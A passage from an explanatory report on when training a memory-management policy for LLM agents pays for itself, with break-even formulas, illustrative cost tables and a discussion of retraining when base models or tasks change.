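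The study also covers only reading. Another agent, paid for separately, had already decided what to write down, so the results don't show that training would help the coding assistant notice the ban on day 1. They do suggest that a team whose model makes poor use of good notes could gain a lot from a fairly small amount of training.

### When training pays for itself

The number of tasks needed to recover the cost of training is

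$$N = \frac{F}{s}$$

where $F$ is the money spent before the policy goes into use and $s$ is the saving per task. If the policy also succeeds more often, the saving has two parts:

$$s = (c_{\text{old}} - c_{\text{new}}) + v\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})$$

Here $c$ is the running cost of a task, $p$ is the chance of success and $v$ is what a success is worth to the team.

Suppose a team spends $10,000, with $2,000 going to computing and $8,000 to staff time. Each task takes 20 model calls of 20,000 tokens, or 400,000 tokens in total, and costs $0.20 at $0.50 per million tokens. These prices are invented. The table shows the break-even point for each of four possible benefits separately, for a small team with 50 tasks a day and a large company with 10,000.

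| Benefit of training | Saving per task | Tasks to break even | 50 tasks a day | 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% fewer tokens | $0.01 | 1,000,000 | 55 years | 100 days |
| 43% fewer tokens | $0.086 | 116,000 | 6 years | 12 days |
| 7 more successes per 100 tasks, worth $5 each | $0.35 | 28,600 | 19 months | 3 days |
| Replaces a frontier model costing $2.00 a task | $1.80 | 5,600 | 111 days | Under a day |

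AgeMem's token savings would never cover a small team's training costs. In this example, better answers are worth more than shorter prompts, and switching from an expensive model to a cheap trained one is worth the most. Engram's claim that training pays for itself within days depends on such a switch. If the notes cost $10,000 to build, training at 5% to 30% of that costs $500 to $3,000. A team that asks 50 questions a day and saves $1.80 on each would recover the training cost in 6 to 33 days, not counting staff time.

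The small team saves less if it must host the trained model itself. One processor at $2.50 an hour costs $60 a day whether or not anyone uses it, or $1.20 per task at 50 tasks a day. The saving per task against the frontier model then falls from $1.80 to $0.80, and the team breaks even after 250 days instead of 111. A provider that hosts trained models and charges by the token would avoid this fixed cost.

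### When the model or the task changes

These periods apply only if the team keeps the same model, but new models come out often. OpenAI alone went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Luna during 2026.

A trained policy is tied to one model because it is stored in that model's parameters. Yan and colleagues had to train each of their four base models separately. A team can keep using its trained open model when a better one appears, but the new model may do at least as well without training.

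The other controllers carry over more easily to a new model. A fixed rule runs with any model, but the team should recheck its settings, because a compaction threshold that suits one model can hurt another. If the team changes the embedding model, the harness must also recompute every record's embedding. Notes are plain text, so a new model can read them immediately. When Zhou and colleagues ran six memory set-ups with four language models, the stronger models generally gave better answers and the ranking of the set-ups changed little.

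Moving to a weaker model is riskier. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-3B cut Nemori's answer rating from 0.78 to 0.45 and SimpleMem's from 0.29 to 0.10. A team that uses a small model to save money may therefore need training that a larger model could do without.

A trained controller doesn't always need retraining when its task changes. Engram's model handled edited notes, but the benefits of training transferred unevenly for AgeMem and Memory-R1, so teams have to test transfer each time.

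Suppose the small team replaces its model every 120 days. It can reuse its tools, training tasks and reward, so each replacement costs only the $2,000 of computing, or about $17 a day. The policy has to save more than that each day before the team starts to recover its $8,000 of staff time.

| Benefit of training | Saving per day at 50 tasks | Left after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 5% fewer tokens | $0.50 | A loss of about $16 |
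| 43% fewer tokens | $4.30 | A loss of about $12 |
| 7 more successes per 100 tasks | $17.50 | Less than $1 |
| Replaces a frontier model, hosted by the token | $90 | About $73 |

With seven more successes per hundred tasks, the team would need about 26 years to recover the cost of the staff time. Only replacing an expensive model still pays, and only while that model stays expensive. If a new untrained model does the same work for $0.50 a task instead of $2.00, the saving drops from $1.80 to $0.30 a task, and the original $10,000 takes almost two years to recover instead of 111 days.
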